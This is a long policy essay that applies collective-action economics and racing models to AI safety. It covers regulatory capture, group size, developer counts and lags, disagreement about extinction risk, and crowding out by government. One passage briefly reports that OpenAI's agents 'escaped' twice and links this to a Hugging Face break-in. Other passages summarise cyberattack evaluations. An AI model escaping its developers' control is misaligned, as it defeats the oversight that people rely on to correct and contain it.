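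A related charge is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that cheaper generics never reach the market. Some companies' lobbying also differs from what they advocate publicly. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts in several states to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

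The companies have some replies. Amodei says that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years despite accusations of this kind. OpenAI wants frontier safety rules to apply only to a handful of well-funded developers, which would spare most small competitors. Protecting a lead also doesn't explain why companies trailing Anthropic endorsed its plan. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

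A commercial motive would not necessarily make an agreement worse. If a joint slowdown also protects the leader's position, the leader's payoff from mutual restraint might rise from 3 to 4, and it would need a discount factor of only 0.25 to keep the agreement. But if the slowdown locks its rival into second place, the rival's payoff might fall from 3 to 2, and the rival would need a discount factor of 0.75. The critics' argument therefore matters most for companies that are behind, which may need compensation or a chance to catch up before they will keep to a common limit.

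On the night of Amodei's essay, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that refusing would show they were seeking regulatory capture. Anthropic's November delay partly meets that challenge. OpenAI had already paused training once after the Hugging Face incident, and Fortune reported in late September that it was pausing again because its agents had escaped a second time. Between the two pauses, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a generational leap.

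## What happens as more developers reach the frontier

Four companies can agree on a common limit on how fast they develop AI more easily than a larger group can. As more developers reach the frontier, cooperation gets harder in several ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Olson emphasised that each member's share of the benefit shrinks as the group grows. If five developers share a $100 billion stake equally, each has $20 billion to lose, but with twenty developers each has $5 billion to lose.

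Monitoring also becomes harder. If all developers monitor one another, five developers form 10 pairs, while twenty form 190. A central inspector would need to visit only twenty sites, so central inspection scales better than mutual monitoring.

With more developers at the frontier, at least one is also more likely to break an agreement to pause. Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of complying, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is 77% with five developers (0.95⁵) but only 36% with twenty (0.95²⁰). To bring the chance for twenty developers up to 77%, each would need a 98.7% chance of complying.

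Real developers don't decide independently. If all twenty followed the same cue, such as a law they expected the government to enforce, they might all comply 95% of the time. But one visible defection could set off others.

A single defection does the most damage to weakest-link goods. Best-shot goods need only one contributor, so larger groups are more likely to provide them. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of paying for a breakthrough that everyone can use, the chance that at least one will is 23% with five developers and 64% with twenty.

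### Do larger groups supply less?

Olson wrote that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". This combines two claims: that a larger group falls further short of the amount of a collective good that would be best for it, and that it supplies less of the good in total. Chamberlin showed in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size* (1974) that the second claim is not generally true.

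The dispute is about how much an actor cuts back when others contribute. Olson assumed in his book that it cuts back by exactly as much as the others add. The formula vᵢ ln G has the same implication, so equal actors supply the same total however many there are. Big and Little cut back by only a third as much, because an ally's spending worked partly like extra income, which Chamberlin calls the income effect.

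The table repeats the calculation for a group of countries that each have Little's budget of 12:

| Number of countries | Each supplies | Total supplied | Best total | Share of best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 12.0 | 16 | 75% |
| 5 | 3.4 | 17.1 | 40 | 43% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 21.8 | 160 | 14% |

The total rises with the number of countries, as Chamberlin found, but it also falls further short of the best total, as Olson expected.

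Supply rises in this way only for "inclusive" goods, which don't shrink as more members share them, such as an industry-wide tax cut. Supply falls for "exclusive" goods, such as the higher price that firms get by restricting output.

*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) reached a stronger result for groups that compete with each other for a prize, such as a favourable government decision. If doubling a member's effort makes the next unit at least twice as burdensome, the larger group is more likely to win, even if its members must divide the prize. If the burden rises more slowly, the larger group is still more likely to win as long as enough of the prize is public. This is because a large group can do a lot while each member supplies only the first, least burdensome units of effort.

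Oliver and Marwell (1988), in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action*, looked at the cost of the good instead. Larger groups do worse if the cost rises in proportion to the number of people who share the good. They do better if the cost is fixed, because they are more likely to include someone willing to pay it, and they may even need fewer contributors. In one example, computer users would give $5 on average towards a $125 program, though some would give more. A group of 100 needs 20 contributors, but a group of 10,000 needs only 16.

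In *Group Size and the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1991), experiments with groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 people also contradicted the usual view that larger groups are worse at providing public goods. But the participants were not business rivals, who might profit from each other's restraint.

### Which conditions fit AI safety

Published safety research fits the optimistic conditions fairly well. A method for detecting deception in AI models takes the same work to discover whether five developers use it or fifty. So more developers will probably produce more safety research in total, though still too little.

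These economic models fit restraint badly because none of them includes members who create the danger that the group wants to avoid. Each new developer is another one that has to hold back, test its AI models and guard their weights, so keeping everyone safe takes more effort as the number of developers grows.

The table also assumes that each new country brings its own budget of 12. If twenty countries had to split the 60 that five countries had, they would supply a total of 5.5, compared with 17.1 from the five, although the best total would still be 40. A new AI company resembles an extra country with its own budget if it attracts new investment, but if it mostly takes customers from existing companies, each of them has less to spend on safety and less to lose.

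Esteban and Ray's cost condition applies to only part of the work on safety. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so each additional one probably costs more to hire. But Esteban and Ray expect the condition to matter less for rich groups, which can contribute money instead of time, and the leading AI companies are very rich.

### A race with more teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. The teams themselves are the source of the danger.

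- Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

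A high μ means that skill matters more than skipping precautions. If μ is 1, a team that abandons all its precautions gains as much as it would by going from the lowest possible skill to the highest.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain and cost are equal when

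s = μ/(en),

or the teams choose complete safety if this is more than 1. The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en).

More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win. A team with a one-in-ten chance of winning expects its own carelessness to matter only one time in ten, but being careless still speeds it up as much as it would with fewer rivals. The risk depends on enmity and the number of teams only through their product, so halving the enmity lowers the risk as much as halving the number of teams. Trust between rivals is therefore valuable even if nobody can stop new ones from entering.

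The next table gives the risk of disaster calculated from the model's formulas, with e set to 1.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 8, two teams | μ = 8, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 12% | 27% |

The race is generally more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows. With more teams, the top two are usually closer together, so the leader takes less care.

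If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the most risk. When capability matters a lot, adding teams can make the race slightly safer, because a weak team is less likely to win.

The leading AI companies are probably closest to the most dangerous case, since they publish their models' test scores and watch each other's releases, although they keep stronger models private. This complicates monitoring, because companies need to know whether their rivals are keeping their promises, but the model suggests that companies become less careful when they know how close their rivals are. Outside evaluators could help by reporting whether a company is following the agreed safety rules without revealing how capable its next model is.

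Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. Their model supports this when a race has one winner and only the winner can cause a disaster. It leaves out disasters that teams finishing later could cause, so it may understate the danger of having many teams.

### Counting the developers

The number of frontier developers depends on how one defines the frontier. Gul defines it differently for each country, counting three American champions and dozens of Chinese developers. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) gives figures from Stanford's latest AI Index: 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones, with a gap of only 2.7% between the best from each country.

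Developers at the frontier are easier to count against a fixed level of capability. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, on which OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, gets 150. By May 2026, at least five other developers had reached that level: Google, Anthropic, Meta, and the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba. A third Chinese company, Z.ai, was less than a tenth of a point short. The scores are uncertain by several points, so the exact number of developers is debatable, but the top score of August 2025 became fairly common in less than nine months.

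The frontier itself had moved on by then. The best American model scored about 159, and the best Chinese one about 152.

Several groups have measured this delay. Epoch AI compares Chinese models with American ones, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models carry out cyberattacks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts how many days open-weight models take to match earlier frontier scores.

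| Measured by | Models behind the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 (Chinese, open-weight) | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 on cyberattacks | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
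| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

These figures don't show a steady trend. The gap measured by AISI has narrowed since 2025, when it was between 6 and 10 months. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026, and a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyberattacks in October 2026. Ahmed's estimate that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind is based on American export controls, the state of Chinese chips, and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output.

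The lag also depends heavily on the task. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, the British and American institutes published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test with 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

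### Cheaper to follow, more expensive to lead

Developers catch up partly because the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold a year. If the price of computing stays the same, matching a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $167 million after one year and $28 million after two.

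The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues used three families of models, all from Meta, to measure how much extra computing power improves a model, and their results ranged from no yearly saving to a fiftyfold one. At the low end, the run would still cost $1 billion after two years, and at the high end it would cost $400,000. These sums leave out researchers' salaries and failed experiments.

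Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 less than six months after GPT-5, and Epoch AI rates it less than two points below GPT-5. Epoch AI also estimates that Moonshot trained it with about an eleventh of the computing power, though it calls its computing figure for GPT-5 speculative.

Leading also becomes more expensive. Leaders benefit from efficiency gains too, and use the savings to build stronger models. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capabilities were rising by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods would have produced about 0.3 units with no extra computing power. Much of the rest came from higher spending. Caixin Global reports $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States, an amount few other countries can approach.

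The rising cost of building frontier models may keep the number of leaders small while the falling cost of matching existing models keeps adding followers. The followers still partly depend on the leaders, because they can copy published methods and train on the output of stronger models.

### The frontier or a danger threshold

How much later developers matter depends on which systems are dangerous. If only the most capable system in the world could escape human control, safety would depend on the few developers who can afford to build it. They form an intermediate group, small enough for its members to notice who contributes. But if any system above a certain level could help someone make a biological weapon, safety would depend on more actors every year, and they could eventually become a latent group, too large for members to notice who contributes.

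Cyberattacks already look more like a threshold problem, where a model can be dangerous once it is capable enough, even if other models are more capable. Kimi K3 was well behind the frontier, but it completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done this before. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each.

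Open weights matter here because nobody can recall them after release. AISI notes that users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards and run copies where no developer can monitor them. The number of actors then depends on who has suitable hardware rather than who can afford to train a model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

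However, the level of ability that counts as dangerous can change as defences improve. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have similar models. An ability that is dangerous in January may be much less so in June if defenders have repaired the software it exploits. Amodei also expects carefully built AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse.

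This complicates the case for pacing. If every leading developer paused for six weeks and Moonshot kept its speed, its 93-day lag would shrink to 51 days, leaving defenders less time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its spread. The leaders would also reach that ability six weeks later, so it might spread on the same date as it would have without the pause, or even later if followers slow down when they have no stronger models to copy. Pacing therefore seems better suited to preventing loss of control of the strongest systems than to preventing widespread misuse.

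An agreement to prevent misuse would have to include every developer able to cross the threshold before defences are ready. By May 2026, six developers had reached GPT-5's level. At least one of them, Moonshot, released the weights of a model that strong, which was enough to make that level of capability available to everybody.

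## How disagreement about catastrophic risk shifts the burden

Each of those six developers and each government has its own view of the danger. An actor's stake depends on that view, so two actors with the same amount to lose can have very different stakes.

Suppose all five actors in the earlier example put the risk at 10%. Actor 1's stake of 50 then comes from a possible loss of 500, and actor 2's stake of 30 from a possible loss of 300. If actor 1 lowers its estimate to 2%, its stake falls to 10. Actor 2 now has the largest stake and becomes the provider, and total effort falls from 50 to 30. Any estimate below 6% has the same effect, because it brings actor 1's stake under 30.

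What this costs each actor depends on who is right.

- If the risk really is 10%, actor 1 saves 50 and loses safety worth about 26, so its mistake leaves it about 24 better off. Actor 2 starts paying 30 and also loses safety worth about 15. The five together are about 31 worse off.
- If the risk really is 2%, the best total for the group is only 20 units. Actor 2 is supplying 10 too many, at its own expense.

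The actors who worry most therefore pay, and sceptics benefit most from that spending when the worriers are right. Even a small actor can end up paying. Actor 4 could lose only 50, but if it put the risk at 80%, its stake would be 40 and it would replace actor 2 as the provider.

With a weakest-link good, a small actor's scepticism can do more damage than a large actor's. If actor 4 lowered its estimate of the risk from 10% to 2%, its stake would fall from 5 to 1, and so would the highest effort all five actors could sustain.

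### Sincere and strategic doubt

A sincere sceptic, whether a state or a firm, contributes nothing to safety because it thinks the danger is small. A free-rider accepts that the danger is large but leaves others to reduce it. A strategic sceptic also thinks the danger is large, but claims to doubt this so that others stop waiting for its contribution.

An actor can make its refusal to contribute more believable by claiming to doubt the risk. In Varian's analysis, actor 1 gains by committing to contribute nothing, and the others are more likely to believe that commitment if actor 1 says the risk is only 2%.

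Sincere sceptics, strategic sceptics and free-riders all behave alike as long as actor 2 contributes. If actor 2 stopped, a sincere sceptic with a stake of 10 would supply 10 units, while a free-rider or strategic sceptic with a real stake of 50 would supply 50. Deliberately stopping to see how an actor responds would be dangerous.

Making a conditional offer is safer. Suppose the others propose to raise total effort from 30 to 100 if actor 1 supplies 50 of it. The extra safety is worth about 60 to actor 1 if its stake is really 50, but only about 12 if its stake is 10. A sincere sceptic will therefore refuse, while a strategic sceptic has reason to accept, though it may hold out for better terms first.

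An actor's private precautions are also evidence of whether it believes its public claims about the risk. A government that calls the danger imaginary while paying for secret tests of it is probably insincere, as is a company whose internal risk estimates are much higher than its public ones.

None of this evidence resolves the disagreement when people believe what suits them. An executive who would lose a fortune in a slowdown may sincerely conclude that no slowdown is needed. In that case, a change in the executive's financial interests might be more persuasive than another test result.

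Alarm can be insincere too. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks has attributed it to a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". But in the five-actor example, an actor that exaggerates its fear only encourages the others to leave the work to it. Exaggeration helps the actor only if it brings some other benefit, such as rules that hurt competitors.

One can also compare a developer's warnings with the policies it asks for. *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, an article in Transformer, objected that Amodei expected powerful AI within a year or two yet wanted to start with transparency laws. His later call for pacing and Anthropic's November delay fit his warnings better.

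### The most optimistic actor decides

When safety depends on the actors' combined effort, the one with the largest stake sets the total, and that is often the one that fears the risk most. But if a single developer can cause the catastrophe, preventing it requires every developer to hold back, and the one that fears it least may go ahead whatever the others think.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed this problem. Several actors can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each wants to act only if the step is good for the world, but each may misjudge that. If the step is harmful and each actor has a probability p of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the probability that at least one of N actors takes it is

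1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at 10%, the chance that at least one actor goes ahead is 41% for five actors and 88% for twenty. The harm comes from letting the highest estimate of the benefits decide, even though no actor in the model is selfish and the actors are not too optimistic on average. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported rabbits to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could "do little harm".

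The same thing happens when any one actor can block something good. If a treaty needs all five signatures, and each party has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it worthless, the treaty fails 41% of the time. So a developer that sees little danger could cause trouble both by going ahead with a risky system and by refusing to join an agreement that would prevent it.

These figures assume that the actors make their mistakes independently. AI developers read the same papers and run similar tests, so their errors probably overlap. If they overlapped completely, the probability would stay at 10%. However, the model leaves out the money developers earn by going ahead, which probably raises p for all of them.

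Actors who know about the problem can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each actor ask what a step would be worth if everyone else had decided against it. In their example, the true value of a step and the error in each estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead if its estimate is above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and 1 with four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the curse affects some actors less than others, because those who allow for their own fallibility act more cautiously.

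But deferring to the majority can be a mistake. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues admit history does not clearly support their advice to conform.

### How far apart the estimates are

The largest of the surveys, from 2023, asked AI researchers how likely human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority gave much higher figures. The audience at the Harvard event gave a median of 40–60% on a similar question before the discussion began, but people who attend such an event are hardly typical.

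The year before, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a four-month tournament. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes how 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, exchanged arguments and revised their forecasts.

Newer figures come from a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy, whom Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues survey every month (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026 for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is still a capable assistant, while in the rapid-progress scenario it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

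In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Noetel and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or caused over $100 billion in damage.

| Respondents | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5% |
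| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | The same | Median 10% |
| 272 experts, late 2025 | Catastrophic outcome by 2030 | Mean of at least 10% for 18 of 24 risks |

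These questions differ too much to compare directly. A $100 billion loss is far more likely than extinction, and Noetel and colleagues' experts assumed that nobody would take additional precautions.

The expert panel's median estimate of catastrophic risk drops from 10% to 2% when progress is slow, the same change that moved the burden from actor 1 to actor 2. Two governments could therefore agree on how dangerous each scenario is and still have stakes that differ fivefold, only because they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

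Some panel members doubted that a catastrophe would grow very large because they expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first. Their optimism depends on others working on safety later. If every government reasoned this way, each might wait for the others to write the rules.

Individual estimates differ far more than these medians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from under 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Its figures for company leaders include 10–30% for Musk and 10–25% for Amodei. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has described the risks as overblown, according to ABC News' *Trump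 calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). A company that put the risk at 25% would have a stake 2,500 times larger than one that put it at 0.01%.

Some people who doubt the most extreme forecasts still want a lot of safety work, but of a different kind. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think AI will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change, which is slowly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but in their first tests expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

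They see alignment as one of many defences and consider society's resilience the most neglected. In the model's terms, they have a high stake in resilience and probably a lower one in pacing. A company that worries mainly about losing control of its systems might have the opposite priorities. Each could think the other was free-riding when each was contributing to a different good.

### Trump's change of tone

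On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, President Donald Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Euronews' *Enter the hoax buster* (2026) contrasts his position with that of Europe and China, which were both calling for guardrails. Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that the Pentagon had also rejected a former Anthropic researcher's warning of extinction.

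Trump's tone then softened. On 29 September he announced the White House accord, which includes internal and external reviews of AI, according to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). By 9 November he was saying that the dangers were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not make the United States fall behind, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). It was unclear how much regulation he would accept. But somebody has to pay for managing a danger, so this position leaves more room for a government contribution than calling the danger a hoax does.

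The September doubt may not have been sincere. In June, the administration had suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, which it would hardly have done if it saw no danger in AI. But it may have feared foreign hackers rather than extinction.

Trump also had reasons to play down the risk. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI安全之争持续发酵，特朗普再谈AI* (2026), the investor Michael Burry argued that Trump could not tolerate the economic collapse that a slowdown would bring. Basu adds that Trump regards the AI boom as a personal achievement. These motives fit both strategic doubt and wishful thinking. His later softening is equally hard to interpret, because AI had become a political liability by September and he may have been responding to voters.

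### Whether shared evidence narrows the gap

The Hugging Face break-in helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing, but it didn't stop Trump from calling the danger a hoax.

Two rational actors can still disagree widely about the risk after seeing the same incident. Suppose the incident is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as it is otherwise. By Bayes' rule, actor 2, which started at 10%, should move to 25%, and actor 1, which started at 2%, should move to about 6%. Actor 2's stake rises from 30 to 75, and actor 1's from 10 to about 29. Total effort increases to 75, but actor 2 still provides all of it.

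Actor 1 would take over again only if the evidence were more than 51 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. By then, actor 1 would put the risk above 50%, and actor 2 would put it above 85%.

Discussion hasn't reduced the disagreement much either. Few participants in the 2022 tournament changed their minds, even though the Forecasting Research Institute offered money for persuading others. The institute then brought sceptics and worried forecasters together to look for the sources of their disagreement. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that neither group moved substantially towards the other. Their forecasts of existential catastrophe were about 20 percentage points apart, and they expected that learning the answer to one of the best short-term questions they had found would narrow the gap by only about 1 point. They disagreed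 much less about the next thousand years, over which the sceptics put the chance of severe harm of some kind at 30% and the worried group put it at 40%.

Joint testing can probably settle narrower questions, such as whether a model can break into a company network. If much of the disagreement is about the speed of progress, as the expert panel's answers suggest, these tests could bring estimates closer together over time. They are less useful for predicting whether a future, more capable system would obey its designers.

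Agreement also does not always indicate good evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the question from the 2023 survey. Their typical answer was about 10%, but models learn from what people have already written, so their answers add little independent evidence.

### Whether agreement on the risk would be enough

The five actors all initially put the risk at 10%, and they still supplied only half of the best amount. Agreement about a risk doesn't remove the reason to free-ride on others' efforts to reduce it. A larger shared loss also wouldn't necessarily deter a race, as Tan found, if each side is certain that its rival will go ahead.

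Agreement about catastrophic risk could make restraint much easier. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, gives an example with two countries. If one of them rushes to build superintelligence, the chance of extinction is 50%, and if both go slowly it is 10%. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to a country and a world order under its own control is worth 1. If its rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5, and holding back is worth more as long as the country values a shared order at 0.56 or above. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described.

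Suppose one country puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% if it rushes and 1% if both go slowly. It will rush unless a shared order is worth at least 0.99 to it. Carlsmith notes that such an actor might not even want an agreement for both to slow down. The other country can't win it over by promising restraint, and would have to convince it that rushing is riskier than it thinks or offer it something else.

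Some measures don't require agreement about the risk. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and several forecasters who expect much faster change support some of the same rules, including transparency from developers, independent audits, and a ban on letting AI improve itself unmonitored. Most of these rules would burden a sceptic far less than a slowdown would, so even a small stake in preventing catastrophe may be enough to justify them.

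## Governments and developers leaving safety costs to each other

Even an audit that optimists and pessimists both accept needs someone to carry it out and someone to pay for it. Governments can pass laws, raise taxes and share secret intelligence, while developers have the models and many of the people who understand them best. Each side can therefore cite what it lacks as a reason to wait for the other, even when it could act alone.

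### When public effort replaces private effort

Suppose actor 1 in the five-actor example is a developer, which supplies 50 units of safety effort when nobody else supplies any. If a government then supplies 20 units of the same kind, the developer cuts back to 30, because each unit beyond a total of 50 costs the developer more than it gains. Economists call this crowding out. Taxpayers pay for 20 units and the developer saves the expense of 20, but total safety effort stays at 50, so safety does not improve.

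Governments and developers each have a reason to wait for the other to pay for safety work. The government's money achieves nothing if the developer would have done the work anyway, and the developer saves a dollar for every dollar it can persuade the government to spend.

Warr (1983), in *The Private Provision of a Public Good Is Independent of the Distribution*, proved a related result about income. Moving money from one contributor to another leaves the total unchanged, even if the two have different tastes. Big and Little, the allies with budgets of 24 and 12, show why. Each spends on defence until the money it has left equals half of their total defence, G. Their combined budget minus defence must therefore equal two halves of G:

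36 − G = G/2 + G/2

This makes G equal to 18, however they divide the 36. If Big gives Little 2, Big's defence spending falls from 15 to 13, Little's rises from 3 to 5, and each still has 9 for other things.

Taxes can have the same effect. If a government takes 2 from Big and 1 from Little and buys 3 units of defence, each ally cuts its own spending by exactly what it paid in tax. Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020), in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, explain that both results arise because contributors find it worthwhile to undo what the government has done.

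*On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) showed that small transfers between contributors have no effect, but larger ones can change who contributes. If Little transferred 6 to Big, Little would stop contributing and the total would rise to 20.

Who pays the tax also matters. If outsiders bought 6 units for Big and Little, the two allies would cut their own combined spending by only 3, and the total would rise to 21. Most taxpayers do not contribute to AI safety voluntarily, so public money probably increases the total spent on safety even when developers respond by spending less.

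In the five-actor example, where the developer cuts back by the full amount whoever pays, a government can still raise the total in three ways:

| Case | Government supplies | Developer supplies | Protection, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government effort | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Government does the same work | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Government does more than the developer would have done | 70 | 0 | 70 |
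| The law forbids the developer to cut back | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Government work makes the developer's work 40% more effective | 20 | 50 | 70 |

Outspending the developer is expensive because the government pays for 70 units to raise the total by 20, and it would have to pay for all 100 to reach the best total for the group.

A legal minimum is cheaper for taxpayers, but it works only if inspectors can tell which efforts are useful. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that under a rigid list of rules, requirements that hardly matter could easily take up 95% of a company's compliance work.

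In the last row, the two kinds of work complement each other. Secret intelligence about foreign hackers, for example, might make a developer's own security work more effective. The developer still supplies 50 units, because with logarithmic benefits a 1% increase in its effort is worth as much to it as before. If a weakest-link good depends on both sides and the government has been doing less, more government work even gives the developer a reason to do more.

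### How much crowding out happens in practice

*An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis* (Andreoni, 1993) tested the theory on economics students in groups of three. Each student had seven tokens. Given the payoffs, self-interested players would contribute three each, although the group would do best if everyone contributed six. In some groups, each student had to contribute two tokens as a tax, so self-interested players would add just one more.

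Counting the tax, the taxed students contributed 0.57 tokens more on average than the untaxed ones, so crowding out was 71.5% rather than 100%. It rose to 84% in the last round before the groups changed, when students could no longer encourage the same partners to give by being generous.

The effect is harder to find outside the laboratory. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017) combined earlier studies and found that, on average, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by $0.64 in experiments but increased them by $0.06 in non-experimental data.

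Government spending may displace more or less private spending among AI companies than among charitable donors. Andreoni explains in NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?* that it fully displaces private giving only if givers don't care whether they pay voluntarily or through taxes. A company gets no warm feeling from giving, but voluntary safety work may win it customers and recruits, which paying a tax would not. Secrecy makes the effect even harder to predict. *Private Information in the BBV Model of Public Goods* shows that when contributors don't know each other's incomes, a dollar of public spending can displace less than a dollar of private spending, exactly a dollar, or more.

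### Losses that fall on the public

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. Limited liability creates it because shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was seeking new funding in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage, and a safety measure would make it one percentage point less likely. The measure is worth $100 billion to society but at most $14 billion to OpenAI's shareholders, who can lose no more than the company's value. If it cost $30 billion, the shareholders would be better off without it.

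The gap widens if shareholders expect the government to rescue the company. If they thought there was a 50% chance of a rescue that also saved their investment, the measure would be worth only $7 billion to them. A rescue is at least conceivable because so much of the stock market depends on expectations about AI.

Hall studied this kind of reliance in laboratory experiments. Participants could fund a public good together and got their money back if they fell short of the target. They provided less of the good voluntarily when a compulsory tax would pay for it if they failed. This form of moral hazard applies mainly to disasters that leave the state able to respond, such as a large cyberattack, because no government could rescue anyone from extinction.

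According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The public cannot opt out of those risks the way investors can by not buying the shares.

Officials also face moral hazard, because if they leave safety to companies, they can blame the companies after an accident. Voluntary government testing may make it even less clear who is responsible, since the company can cite the test and the government can cite the company's decision to release the model.

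### Who pays now

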